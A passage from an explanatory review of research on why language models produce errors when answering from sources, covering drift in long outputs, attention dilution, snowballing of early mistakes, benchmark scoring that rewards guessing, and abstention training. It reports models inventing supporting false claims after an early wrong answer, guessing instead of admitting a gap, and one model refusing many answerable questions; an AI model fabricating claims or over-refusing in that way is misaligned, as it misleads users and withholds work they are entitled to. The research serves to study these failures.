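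LLaMa2-70B's biographies had an average score of 0.78. Spataru and colleagues call this very high, since they would expect about 0.5 for a text with no clear separation. But the score always uses the most favourable cut, which raises it even when the order is random. If the ten facts above came in reverse order, with most of the errors early, a cut after the first fact would still give 0.72. The researchers limit this effect by requiring a minimum number of facts on each side of the cut. With a minimum of two, the reversed text scores 0.56.

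Their significance test is a better guide than the average score. It estimates how often a random reordering of the same facts would score at least as high, and a little over 40% of the biographies drifted by this test. Six other models, including GPT-4, had average scores between 0.77 and 0.79. The smaller LLaMa2 models scored nearly as high as the 70B version, at 0.76 and 0.77, although they got fewer facts right.

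The errors also began sooner than a gradual decline would suggest. In 37% of the biographies, the drift point came within the first tenth of the facts, and fewer than 7% had ten correct facts before the first wrong one. A text's length did not correlate with its drift score.

The model wrote these biographies without a source document, from a one-line prompt with the person's name, so the errors are not grounding errors. Biographies also tend to start with easy facts, such as a person's occupation. In one example, the model gets a single fact about a rugby player right and then invents the teams he played for. The model may have run out of accurate information, which would produce a high drift score even if length had no effect.

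### What early stopping costs

If errors gather at the end of a text, stopping earlier should make it more accurate. Spataru and colleagues tested this with the end-of-text token, which marks the end of a model's output. Normally, a model generates text until the software picks that token or reaches a length limit. The researchers instead stopped generation as soon as the token was among the ten most probable next tokens.

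Accuracy rose from 44.6% to 70.3%, but the average biography shrank from 44 facts to 5 and kept 18.9% of the correct facts. A looser rule, which stopped when the token was among the top five, gave 58.0% accuracy and kept 42.7% of the correct facts. Stopping exactly at the drift point would have given 81.7% accuracy and kept 41.8%. No real system can do this, because finding the drift point requires knowing which facts are wrong.

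Better stopping rules need more computation. One rule sampled alternative texts from the model and stopped when new sentences no longer agreed well with them. At its strictest setting, it matched the accuracy of the top-ten rule and kept 34.7% of the correct facts, but it needed tens of times as much computation. The researchers also tried generating several versions of each sentence and keeping the one that agreed best with the sampled texts, which raised accuracy to 53.3% with little loss of length.

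Outside information did not correct the drift, though the researchers had hoped it would. With one call to a question-answering system per biography, accuracy was 43.9%, slightly below the baseline. With unlimited calls, accuracy rose to 54.4%, but the texts shrank to an average of 19 facts, and 54 of the 500 contained no facts at all. The looser stopping rule did better without using outside information.

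### Drift in summaries of long documents

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, looked for drift in texts that do have a source. Four models summarized documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the long summaries were up to 30% of the document's length. They broke every summary sentence into single facts. A smaller model then estimated how strongly each sentence of the document supported each fact, and the highest estimate became the fact's faithfulness score, from 0 to 1.

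They divided each summary into five equal parts. Averaged over the eight document lengths, the long summaries of Wikipedia articles scored as follows for two of the models:

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Llama3.1-8B became less faithful at every step. It also became less faithful towards the end of its summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports, and its score fell below 0.5 late in the longest medical summaries. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generally scored lowest at the end too. But Mistral-7B was often least faithful at the beginning, so the transformer design alone does not explain drift.

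Low scores at the end of a summary might be caused by the scoring method. It compares each fact with one sentence of the document at a time, so it would mark down the broad statements that often close a summary, which draw on many parts of the document. To see whether summaries naturally become less faithful towards the end, the researchers scored human-written summaries of news articles. Those scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while scores for Llama3.1-8B's summaries of the same kind of article fell below 0.6 in the last part. This makes the scoring method a less likely explanation, at least for news.

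Yang and colleagues then tried four ways of preventing the decline, using Llama3.1-8B and documents of 7,000 tokens. BooookScore splits the document into chunks, summarizes each and merges the summaries. MInference makes each token attend to only part of the input, mainly to save computation. LongWriter is a version of the model with extra training on long outputs. AdaCAD subtracts the influence of the model's memory where it disagrees with the source.

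| Method | Average of first four fifths | Last fifth | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Chunk and merge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| MInference | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| LongWriter | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| AdaCAD | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

Chunking and merging removed most of the gap. AdaCAD widened it because it made the earlier parts of the summary more faithful but left the end unchanged. Over the whole summary, both methods scored 0.77 for faithfulness. If memory increasingly overrode the source as the text grew, subtracting memory, as AdaCAD does, should have helped most at the end, but it did not help there at all.

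The smaller differences are weak evidence, because the untreated model's scores for the same fifth differ by up to 0.07 between two experiments with documents of the same length.

### Dilution

The most common explanation of drift is that the source's share of the model's attention shrinks. The weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1, so every token the model writes competes with the source. If a head spread its attention evenly, a source of *P* tokens would receive the following share after the model had written *t* tokens:

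source's share = *P* / (*P* + *t*)

With a 1,000-token source, that is 91% after 100 written tokens, 50% after 1,000 and 20% after 4,000.

Real attention heads weight tokens unevenly, so they can compensate for dilution fairly easily. An attention weight is proportional to e raised to a score that the head calculates for each token. If the tokens of a 1,000-token source score 1.4 higher than the rest, each gets about four times the weight, and the source still receives half of the attention after the model has written 4,000 tokens. Dilution still tends to reduce the source's share as the text grows, and how far the model offsets this depends on its training.

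Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, found that attention to the prompt fell during writing in nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. With a context of 1,446 tokens, it was close to zero throughout. They combined this attention with two other measurements: how far the model's internal state had moved since the end of the prompt, and whether its next-token probabilities had become unusually concentrated or spread out. The resulting index predicted poor performance with an AUROC of 0.95 and was closely correlated with repetition. This does not show that lost attention was the cause. Concentrated probabilities are typical of repetitive text, so part of the index measures nearly the same thing as the outcome.

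Yang and colleagues' attention measurements are also suggestive. Llama3.1-8B, which drifted, gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or the middle one. Mistral-7B, which mostly did not drift, spread its attention about equally across the three. But these are only two models, and they differ in many other ways.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with simple dilution. In summaries of up to 200 words, the decline at the end was about the same for 1,000-token documents as for 8,000-token ones. Two hundred words are roughly 260 tokens, so if attention were spread evenly, the shorter document would still receive 79% of it at the end of the summary and the longer one 97%. If dilution caused the decline, the decline should have been much smaller for the longer documents.

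### The "no-hair" result

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a prompt's influence fades. It is named after the "no-hair" theorems in physics, which state that a black hole keeps almost no trace of the matter that formed it.

One cannot measure the fading by letting a model write freely from two prompts, because the two texts would soon differ and the model's internal state would reflect the texts as well as the prompts. Xiang therefore followed both prompts with the same human-written passage. Any remaining difference between the two internal states, which Xiang calls the offset, must then come from the prompts. It shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens *t* since the prompt:

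offset ∝ *t*^(−α)

The offset fades faster when α is larger. If α is 1, going from 100 tokens to 1,000 reduces the offset to a tenth. A fixed prompt's share of attention eventually falls at this same rate if attention is spread evenly over all tokens. Beyond the first layers, trained models had an α of about 0.55 to 0.7. At 0.6, the same tenfold increase leaves about a quarter of the offset.

How much the prompts differed had little effect on the rate. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, a small trained model, α was 0.69 for prompts that differed in one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. A single detail, such as a number in a source, has a smaller effect on the model's state at first, but that effect fades no faster than the effect of everything else.

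The prompt's influence faded more slowly in models with random weights (α of about 0.2 to 0.5) than in trained ones. Xiang attributes this to relay, a second route for information. Written tokens absorb some information about the prompt at each layer, and later tokens can get it from them without attending to the prompt itself. Relay carries most of the remaining offset in untrained models, and early training weakens it.

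The theorem states that the offset must eventually vanish if the passage after the prompt is fixed. For a prompt of *P* tokens and a model with *L* layers:

offset ≤ *C* × *P* × (*L* + ln *t*)^(*L*−1) / *t*

The 1/*t* factor comes from dilution. The logarithmic factor accounts for relay, which can slow the decline but not stop it. The proof assumes that a head's attention scores stay within fixed limits, so no head can give the prompt enough weight to offset dilution forever.

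In practice those limits are so wide that the constant *C* is enormous. If the highest and lowest scores differ by *D*, the bound is useful only when *t* is far greater than *P* × e^*D*. In three early layers of trained Pythia-160m, *D* was typically 17 or 18. Even with a 30-token prompt, *t* would have to reach billions of tokens, but Xiang's measurements stop at about 2,000. The paper describes the bound as uninformative at the measured lengths, so the theorem does not explain the measured values of α.

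Xiang's direct intervention says more about causes. It raises the attention scores of the prompt tokens by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so as to offset the dilution. As a control, Xiang gave the same increase to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage that followed. These are the results for trained Pythia-160m, where perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

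| Change to attention scores | α in the last measured layer | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | – |
| Prompt, half strength | 0.48 | 2.6% |
| Control, half strength | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| Prompt, full strength | 0.25 | 16.1% |
| Control, full strength | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Raising attention to the prompt slowed the fading far more than the control did, which is good evidence that dilution causes the model's internal state to lose prompt information. The experiment did not test whether dilution causes grounding errors. The prompts were about 30 tokens long, the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the passages were unrelated to the prompts. A model summarizing a document may keep attending to it because the summary depends on its content.

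Xiang told a small version of Qwen2.5 to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. Giving the prompt extra attention raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In a somewhat larger version, a constant increase in attention worked as well as one that grew with the text. The growing increase also raised the share of answers that discussed the instruction itself in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The constant increase caused less of this side effect.

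Xiang also let models write freely and checked how much could be inferred about the prompt from the text alone. After 512 tokens, the prompt's wording and details could no longer be recovered, but the language it was written in usually could. The language persisted because the first words were in it and each later word followed from the ones before. An early mistake could persist in the same way.

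### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied how an early mistake leads a model to write further false claims that support it. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It wrongly answered no and added that 13 × 745 = 9677. When they asked it separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no.

The researchers built three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set was about whether a number was prime, and the second was about whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights between cities and was about whether a traveller could get from one city to another. All of these questions take several steps to work out, but GPT-4 began its answer with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98% of the time.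 The models had in effect committed to an answer before doing the work, and the explanation then had to fit it. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.9%.

When a model gave a wrong answer, the team took the false claim from its explanation and asked the same model about that claim in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. A lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain most of these claims.

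The flight questions are the closest to grounded generation, because the prompt contains every fact the model needs. In one case, GPT-4 proposed a route that included a flight from city K to city G, which was not in the list it had been given. Given the same list in a new session, it correctly said there was no such flight. Dilution is an unlikely cause of this grounding error, because the list was short and the model had written only a few words when it invented the flight.

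Two features of the test probably make snowballing look more common than it is in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that a model is likely to get wrong if it answers at once. In the prime-number set, the correct answer to the follow-up question was also always "no", because a prime number is divisible only by 1 and itself. A model that tended to say "no" would therefore appear to recognise its mistakes.

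Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors. The error rate was zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime numbers and at most 30% on the flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, because a mistake in one step carried over into the next. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when there were only two, and then listed a third. Making word choice more random did not help.

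Snowballing can produce the same curve as dilution. Suppose a model gets 2% of its claims wrong until its first error and 10% wrong afterwards. Among 50-claim answers, 36% would contain no errors, but the average error rate would still rise from 2% at the first claim to about 7% at the fiftieth, because more answers would already contain an error by then. Averages by position, such as those of Yang and colleagues, therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations. A better test would be to examine only answers that had no errors up to a given point. Under dilution, the next claim would be more likely to be wrong late in the answer than early on, whereas under snowballing alone the risk would be the same.

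### Errors that return in later turns

In a conversation, early mistakes have more time to do damage, because each new prompt includes the model's earlier answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model wrote a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers, giving each conversation three turns. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for their factual claims. An automatic judge then searched the web to check whether each cited source existed and supported the claim.

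Error rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own mistakes, since the same wrong references often came back. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 gave 166 wrong references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them later, or 20%. The other models repeated less. DeepSeek-Reasoner, for example, repeated 16 of 433, or just under 4%.

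This shows that errors do carry over, but most wrong references never reappeared. Repeating them can explain only part of the rise, unless early mistakes also do harm in less visible ways. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. The instructions asked for specific questions that built on the conversation, which would tend to be about finer details, and the models did worse on obscure facts.

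The programming conversations support that suspicion, because their error rate fell with each turn. The researchers noticed that these conversations usually started with a broad request and narrowed to a particular function or bug, which left less room for invention. Here too, the models had their earlier answers in context. The user's next question seems to matter at least as much as the number of turns.

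Most of the models in *HalluHard* worked from memory, but two were also tested with web search, which is closer to RAG. Search made invented references much rarer. In the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Even with search, the cited source did not support the claim in 29.5% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Some of these failures are not strictly grounding errors, because the models could not open PDF files and may never have seen the full text of the papers they cited.

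### Evidence that drift is limited

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that models' drift from their task levels off in long conversations, whereas it would keep growing if mistakes always led to more mistakes. The researchers had three open models play customers with fixed goals, such as changing a flight booking, and compared each model's next-word probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard for staying on task. The difference fluctuated within a fairly narrow band. Reminding the models of their goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced the difference, and for Llama-3.1-8B its estimated long-run level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

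The researchers also found that after an unusually large difference, the next one tended to be smaller, which they interpret as a force pulling the model back. Random fluctuation alone would produce the same pattern, so the narrow band is stronger evidence of such a force. Neither result is about grounding errors, since a model can stay on task and still misquote a document, and output that differs from GPT-4.1's is not necessarily wrong. The benefit of reminders, however, fits with dilution, because a reminder puts the important text close to where the model is writing.

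In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that how errors build up depends on the task. If each part of a text depends mainly on the parts near it, as in much computer code, the accumulated error has an upper limit. If distant parts depend on one another, as in free-form writing, the accumulated error cannot stay below a certain level, though periodic checks that correct mistakes during writing reduce it. The difference between tasks would fit the contrast between programming and the other subjects in *HalluHard*, although the narrowing questions explain that contrast more simply.

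Some researchers have looked at the length of the source instead of the length of the answer. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label 660 summaries, written by ten models from 66 passages. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, some models made more errors on shorter passages. Vectara saw the opposite tendency on its newer articles, so longer sources are not consistently harder or easier to summarize. *FaithBench* is also weak evidence about length, because it includes only passages on which automatic detectors disagreed about many of the summaries, and few of those passages are longer than 400 words.

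Drift concerns the length of the answer, so this result does not count against it. Dilution would even predict the result, because a short source loses its share of attention sooner. If attention were spread evenly, then after 100 written tokens a 130-token passage would receive 57% of it and a 500-token passage 83%. But the errors suggest another cause. Bao and colleagues examined a random sample of errors on short passages and found that the models had often added information that the passage did not contain. The models seem to have done so because a short passage gave them little to report.

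## The view that sources leave gaps and training rewards filling them

The short passages in *FaithBench* suggest a further explanation. A source can be accurate and still not contain what the user asked for. A careful writer would leave the point out or say that the source does not cover it, but a model often answers anyway. This view holds that models do so because their training rewarded answering. It can explain why some models in RAGTruth turned a blank field into "no outdoor seating" without assuming a conflict with memory or a long answer.

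Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, produces errors even if the text contains none, and that later training fails to remove them because the usual tests give no credit for "I don't know".

### How imitation produces errors

The first step compares writing with a task that seems easier, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are random but plausible errors. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that cannot separate true statements from false ones in this way will also write false ones:

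error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual frequency in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

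Birthdays are the standard example of an arbitrary fact. No pattern reveals a stranger's birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If a person's birthday was not in the training text, the model can judge a proposed date no better than chance, so the formula puts the error rate in writing close to 100%. More generally, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The share that appears once indicates how many facts the text misses altogether, just as a wildlife survey that records many species only once has probably missed many others.

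None of this makes errors inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although its output would be a poor imitation of human text. The second step of the argument therefore has to explain why developers have not trained models to abstain.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

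Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and it gets one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If it always guesses, it scores about 20 points and makes about 80 false statements. If it always abstains, it makes no false statements but scores 0, so a leaderboard would rank it lower.

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the question, and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the average score for answering is:

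*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows how the same two guesses fare at different thresholds:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score, 20% chance of being right | Average score, 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.20 | 0.20 |
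| 0.9 | 9 | −7.00 | −1.00 |

The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its formula gives 3. The researchers want the main benchmarks to include such penalties. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if a dozen better-known tests kept rewarding guesses.

The arithmetic is sound, but the claim about causes goes further than the evidence. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different marking schemes and compare them. OpenAI's own summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. The 2025 paper *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* similarly treats grading as amplifying errors that have other causes.

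### Which parts apply to answers written from a source

The result about birthdays concerns facts that a model has to supply from its training. If a retrieved document gives the birthday, how often the date appeared in training no longer matters. It matters again when the document omits the date and the model relies on its training instead.

The general formula allows for a prompt, which could include retrieved documents. But when the document makes the right answer easy to recognise, the error rate in judging is close to zero, and so is the minimum error rate in writing. The formula is therefore not very informative about such cases.

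The scoring argument applies fully to source-grounded generation. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing whenever a search fails to settle the question. This marking can also reward a grounding error, because it checks whether an answer is true and not whether the source supports it, so a correct guess from memory earns a full point. FACTS Grounding checks for support but also fails evasive answers, so an unsure model may still score no worse by guessing than by evading the question.

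In a long answer, leaving out a doubtful detail is equivalent to saying "I don't know." The theory treats long answers crudely, counting any answer with at least one falsehood as an error. But it fits the RAGTruth data, in which unsupported additions far outnumbered contradictions.

### When the documents are not sufficient

A direct test of this view has to separate questions the documents settle from those they don't. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a Google-led study presented at ICLR 2025, defines a context as sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be true, so one can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. For example, a document that says only that Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to tell which country he lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he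 took a train from Paris to Marseille.

People labelled 115 pairs of questions and documents in this way. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of their labels when given instructions and one worked example. Checking only whether the known answer appeared in the documents matched 81%. The researchers then used Gemini to label larger collections. In MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the documents were insufficient for 55.4% of questions. Even in FreshQA, which comes with hand-picked web pages, they were insufficient for 22.6%.

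On the 115 hand-labelled questions, five models performed as follows. The remaining answers were correct.

| Model | Sufficient documents: abstained | Sufficient documents: wrong | Insufficient documents: abstained | Insufficient documents: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
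| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors fit the view best. It gave 21 wrong answers, 19 of them to questions that the documents did not settle. But the documents were sufficient for 8 of GPT-4o's 16 wrong answers and 11 of Gemini 1.5 Flash's 21. The questions were deliberately hard, and there were so few that the differences between models are uncertain. Still, gaps in the documents explain some models' errors much better than others'.

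Models also answered more often when given documents. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents but on only 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of this is the intended effect of retrieval, since the documents often contain the answer. Joren and colleagues suggest that some of it is overconfidence caused by the presence of any related text.

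Making models abstain whenever the documents are insufficient would discard many correct answers. On the larger collections, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases, the model combined a partial clue in the documents with something it remembered. These answers count as successes in the study, though a user who wanted only what the documents support would disagree.

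The researchers therefore built a system that uses a smaller model's label of whether the documents are sufficient, along with the answering model's self-reported confidence. A simple statistical model combines the two into a score, and the system abstains if the score is too low. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model and dataset. The gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B on its safest answers to HotpotQA, another set of questions that often require several facts. There was no gain for the same model on MuSiQue, because the sufficiency label did not help predict its errors.

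### Recognising a gap and acting on it

Models might answer such questions because they fail to detect that something is missing. Or they might detect the gap and answer anyway, as we would expect if training had taught them to guess.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for evidence in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models answerable and unanswerable questions from three collections. In two of these, the question comes with a text that may lack the answer. Just before the model wrote its first word, they calculated a margin:

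margin = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, and its sign matched the model's behavior 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions and separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models' internal states carry information about gaps. Yet the margin was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

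The researchers traced the margin to a small share of each model's attention heads and feed-forward layers, typically about 5%. Earlier parts promoted answering, and later parts promoted abstention, often too weakly. Unnecessary abstentions almost disappeared when the researchers amplified the first group tenfold, but amplifying the second group had little effect on unsupported answers, even at a thousandfold. A small classifier that used the activity of all these parts improved on the model's own decisions by 12.2 percentage points.

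Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of control, not knowledge. That fits the idea that models have learned to answer despite a gap, but the experiment cannot show whether benchmark scoring taught them to. The signal was also far from perfect, with an AUROC of only 0.64 for the smallest Llama model on reading-comprehension passages, so models may fail to recognise some gaps.

Larger models also have trouble with incomplete or defective sources. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text and altered the question or the text. They might remove a chief executive's name or ask about a division that the company does not have. The model had to answer if it still could and otherwise refuse, giving a code for the type of defect. The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one document (Claude 4 Sonnet)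 and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). Neither larger models nor longer reasoning consistently improved the results.

These scores overstate how often models guess, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure. With one document, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused. But it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered, so it did not recognise gaps well.

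### The right answer among similar records

Sometimes the documents contain the correct answer alongside others that seem equally plausible. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports a test by Seekr, an AI vendor, with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. With only the correct statement in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% correctly and Qwen2.5-72B 92.5%. When Seekr added similar statements from other years, accuracy fell to 85.0% and 87.5%. Seekr traced such errors to the models' use of the wrong statement.

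When a full system had to search all the statements, accuracy on answered questions was only 37.1% and 30.4%, but most of that further drop came from retrieving the wrong record. The loss after successful retrieval was eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen. Seekr's test is therefore weak evidence on its own, especially because the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

Independent research points the same way. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading an irrelevant passage is by giving a model only that passage and the question, with an instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer:

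distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

A high score means the model treats a related passage as if it answered the question. For example, if the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, a passage with his son's date of birth might score close to 1. Passages with higher scores also did more damage when the prompt included the correct passage too, which suggests that the same weakness leads models to fill gaps and to pick the wrong record.

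Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones (distractors). When all four distractors were weak, accuracy was about 80%. Replacing one with a strong distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 points when it was in the middle and by more than 7 when it came last. With the better search programs, over 60% of questions had at least one strong distractor among the top ten results.

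Better search can make this worse. Both studies found that stronger retrieval programs return more distracting passages along with more relevant ones, because an irrelevant passage that the search program ranks highly is also likely to mislead the model. Relevant passages can also cause errors. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes cases in which each passage led to the right answer on its own but all of them together led to a wrong one.

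### Position in a long input

If a model overlooks a passage, the effect is much the same as if the passage were missing. Earlier research by Liu and colleagues found that models were worse at using information from the middle of a long input than from its beginning or end, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

How much this still matters depends on the task and the length of the input. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions, and the model found all 26 planted facts wherever they were. But *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long documents, still found the lowest accuracy in the middle when models had to recover words or paragraphs. For sentences, most models did best in the middle, apparently because they relied on superficial cues. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), performance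 is weakest in the middle until the input fills about half of the model's maximum length. Beyond that, models increasingly favour information near the end.

In ordinary RAG, with five or ten short passages, a passage's position seems to matter little. Cuconasu and colleagues found differences of up to 5 points when they moved one relevant passage among weak distractors. When they used real search results, arranging the passages to suit the model's positional bias did no better than shuffling them. Relevant passages and strong distractors both tend to rank near the top, so an arrangement that favours one often favours the other. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the shape and size of the position effect depend on the model, the length of the input and the task.

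### Errors when the source settles the question

The main objection to the guessing view is that models make mistakes even when the source isn't missing anything. In the hand-labelled test, every model gave some wrong answers when the documents were sufficient, and in Seekr's test both models made mistakes when given only the correct statement. The passage about ultrasounds stated exactly which weeks give the best pictures.

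Some of these cases may not be model errors. Joren and colleagues found that the documents sometimes contradicted the benchmark's official answer, so a model could be marked wrong for following its source. In other cases the model failed to combine several facts or do the arithmetic. The researchers could not determine the cause of a substantial number of cases.

Besides guessing, Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to poor models, meaning models that are not up to the task. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counted such letters reliably. More information would not have helped DeepSeek-V3, and they acknowledge that search may not prevent such errors.

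A defender of this view could reply that a text might be clear to a person but still leave a model unsure, so marking answers only as right or wrong would encourage guessing here too. This is possible, but it replaces a claim about gaps in sources with a claim about the model's uncertainty. The new claim would need evidence that models are unsure when they misread a clear document.

### Training models to abstain

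If training taught models to guess, different training should teach them to stop. An early attempt by Joren and colleagues went badly. They trained Mistral-7B on 2,000 questions with documents and, in one version, replaced the answers to 400 questions that had insufficient documents with "I don't know". These are the results on MuSiQue:

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
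| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Ordinary answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| One in five answers changed to "I don't know" | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Training on ordinary answers eliminated abstention. This is some of the most direct evidence that training can teach a model to fill gaps, although the training involved imitating answers rather than benchmark grading. Adding "I don't know" restored little abstention and made the model less accurate.

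Research in 2026 has relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Training can therefore reward abstaining directly. Giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as the penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. This supports the claim that rewards affect guessing, but it also means that reducing false answers can reduce correct ones.

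Other methods try to make abstention more useful or reduce its drawbacks. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to decline an unanswerable question and then state what is missing or ask for it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards models for less redundant reasoning. On average across four model families, the trained models guessed less often when a task lacked necessary information and stayed about as accurate on answerable questions.

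These gains may not carry over to other subjects or models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) still describes abstention as poor across many types of unanswerable question. It cites evidence that training on example answers generalises badly and that further training can erode a model's ability to abstain. There is also little evidence yet on retrieved documents. *TIAR* (2026), another reinforcement learning method, brought models with about 8 billion parameters closer to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on tests of abstention. In RAG, the decision to abstain should depend on whether the documents are sufficient, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

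## Which explanation accounts for which errors

All three explanations can account for the same error. If an answer gives a company's revenue for the wrong year, the model may have remembered the figure from training, drifted from the source after a thousand words, or picked the wrong one of several similar records. The answer alone does not show which of these happened, so one has to change something about the task and check whether the error persists.

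### Tests that separate the causes

The table below shows what each explanation predicts in its simplest form. The view about gaps has two columns because a missing answer has different effects from an answer surrounded by look-alikes. The last column also covers plain misreading.

| Change | Memory overrode the source | The source had lost its hold | The model filled a gap | The model mixed up similar items in the source |
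|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the source | Error stays | Error stays | Error stays, or another guess replaces it | Error goes |
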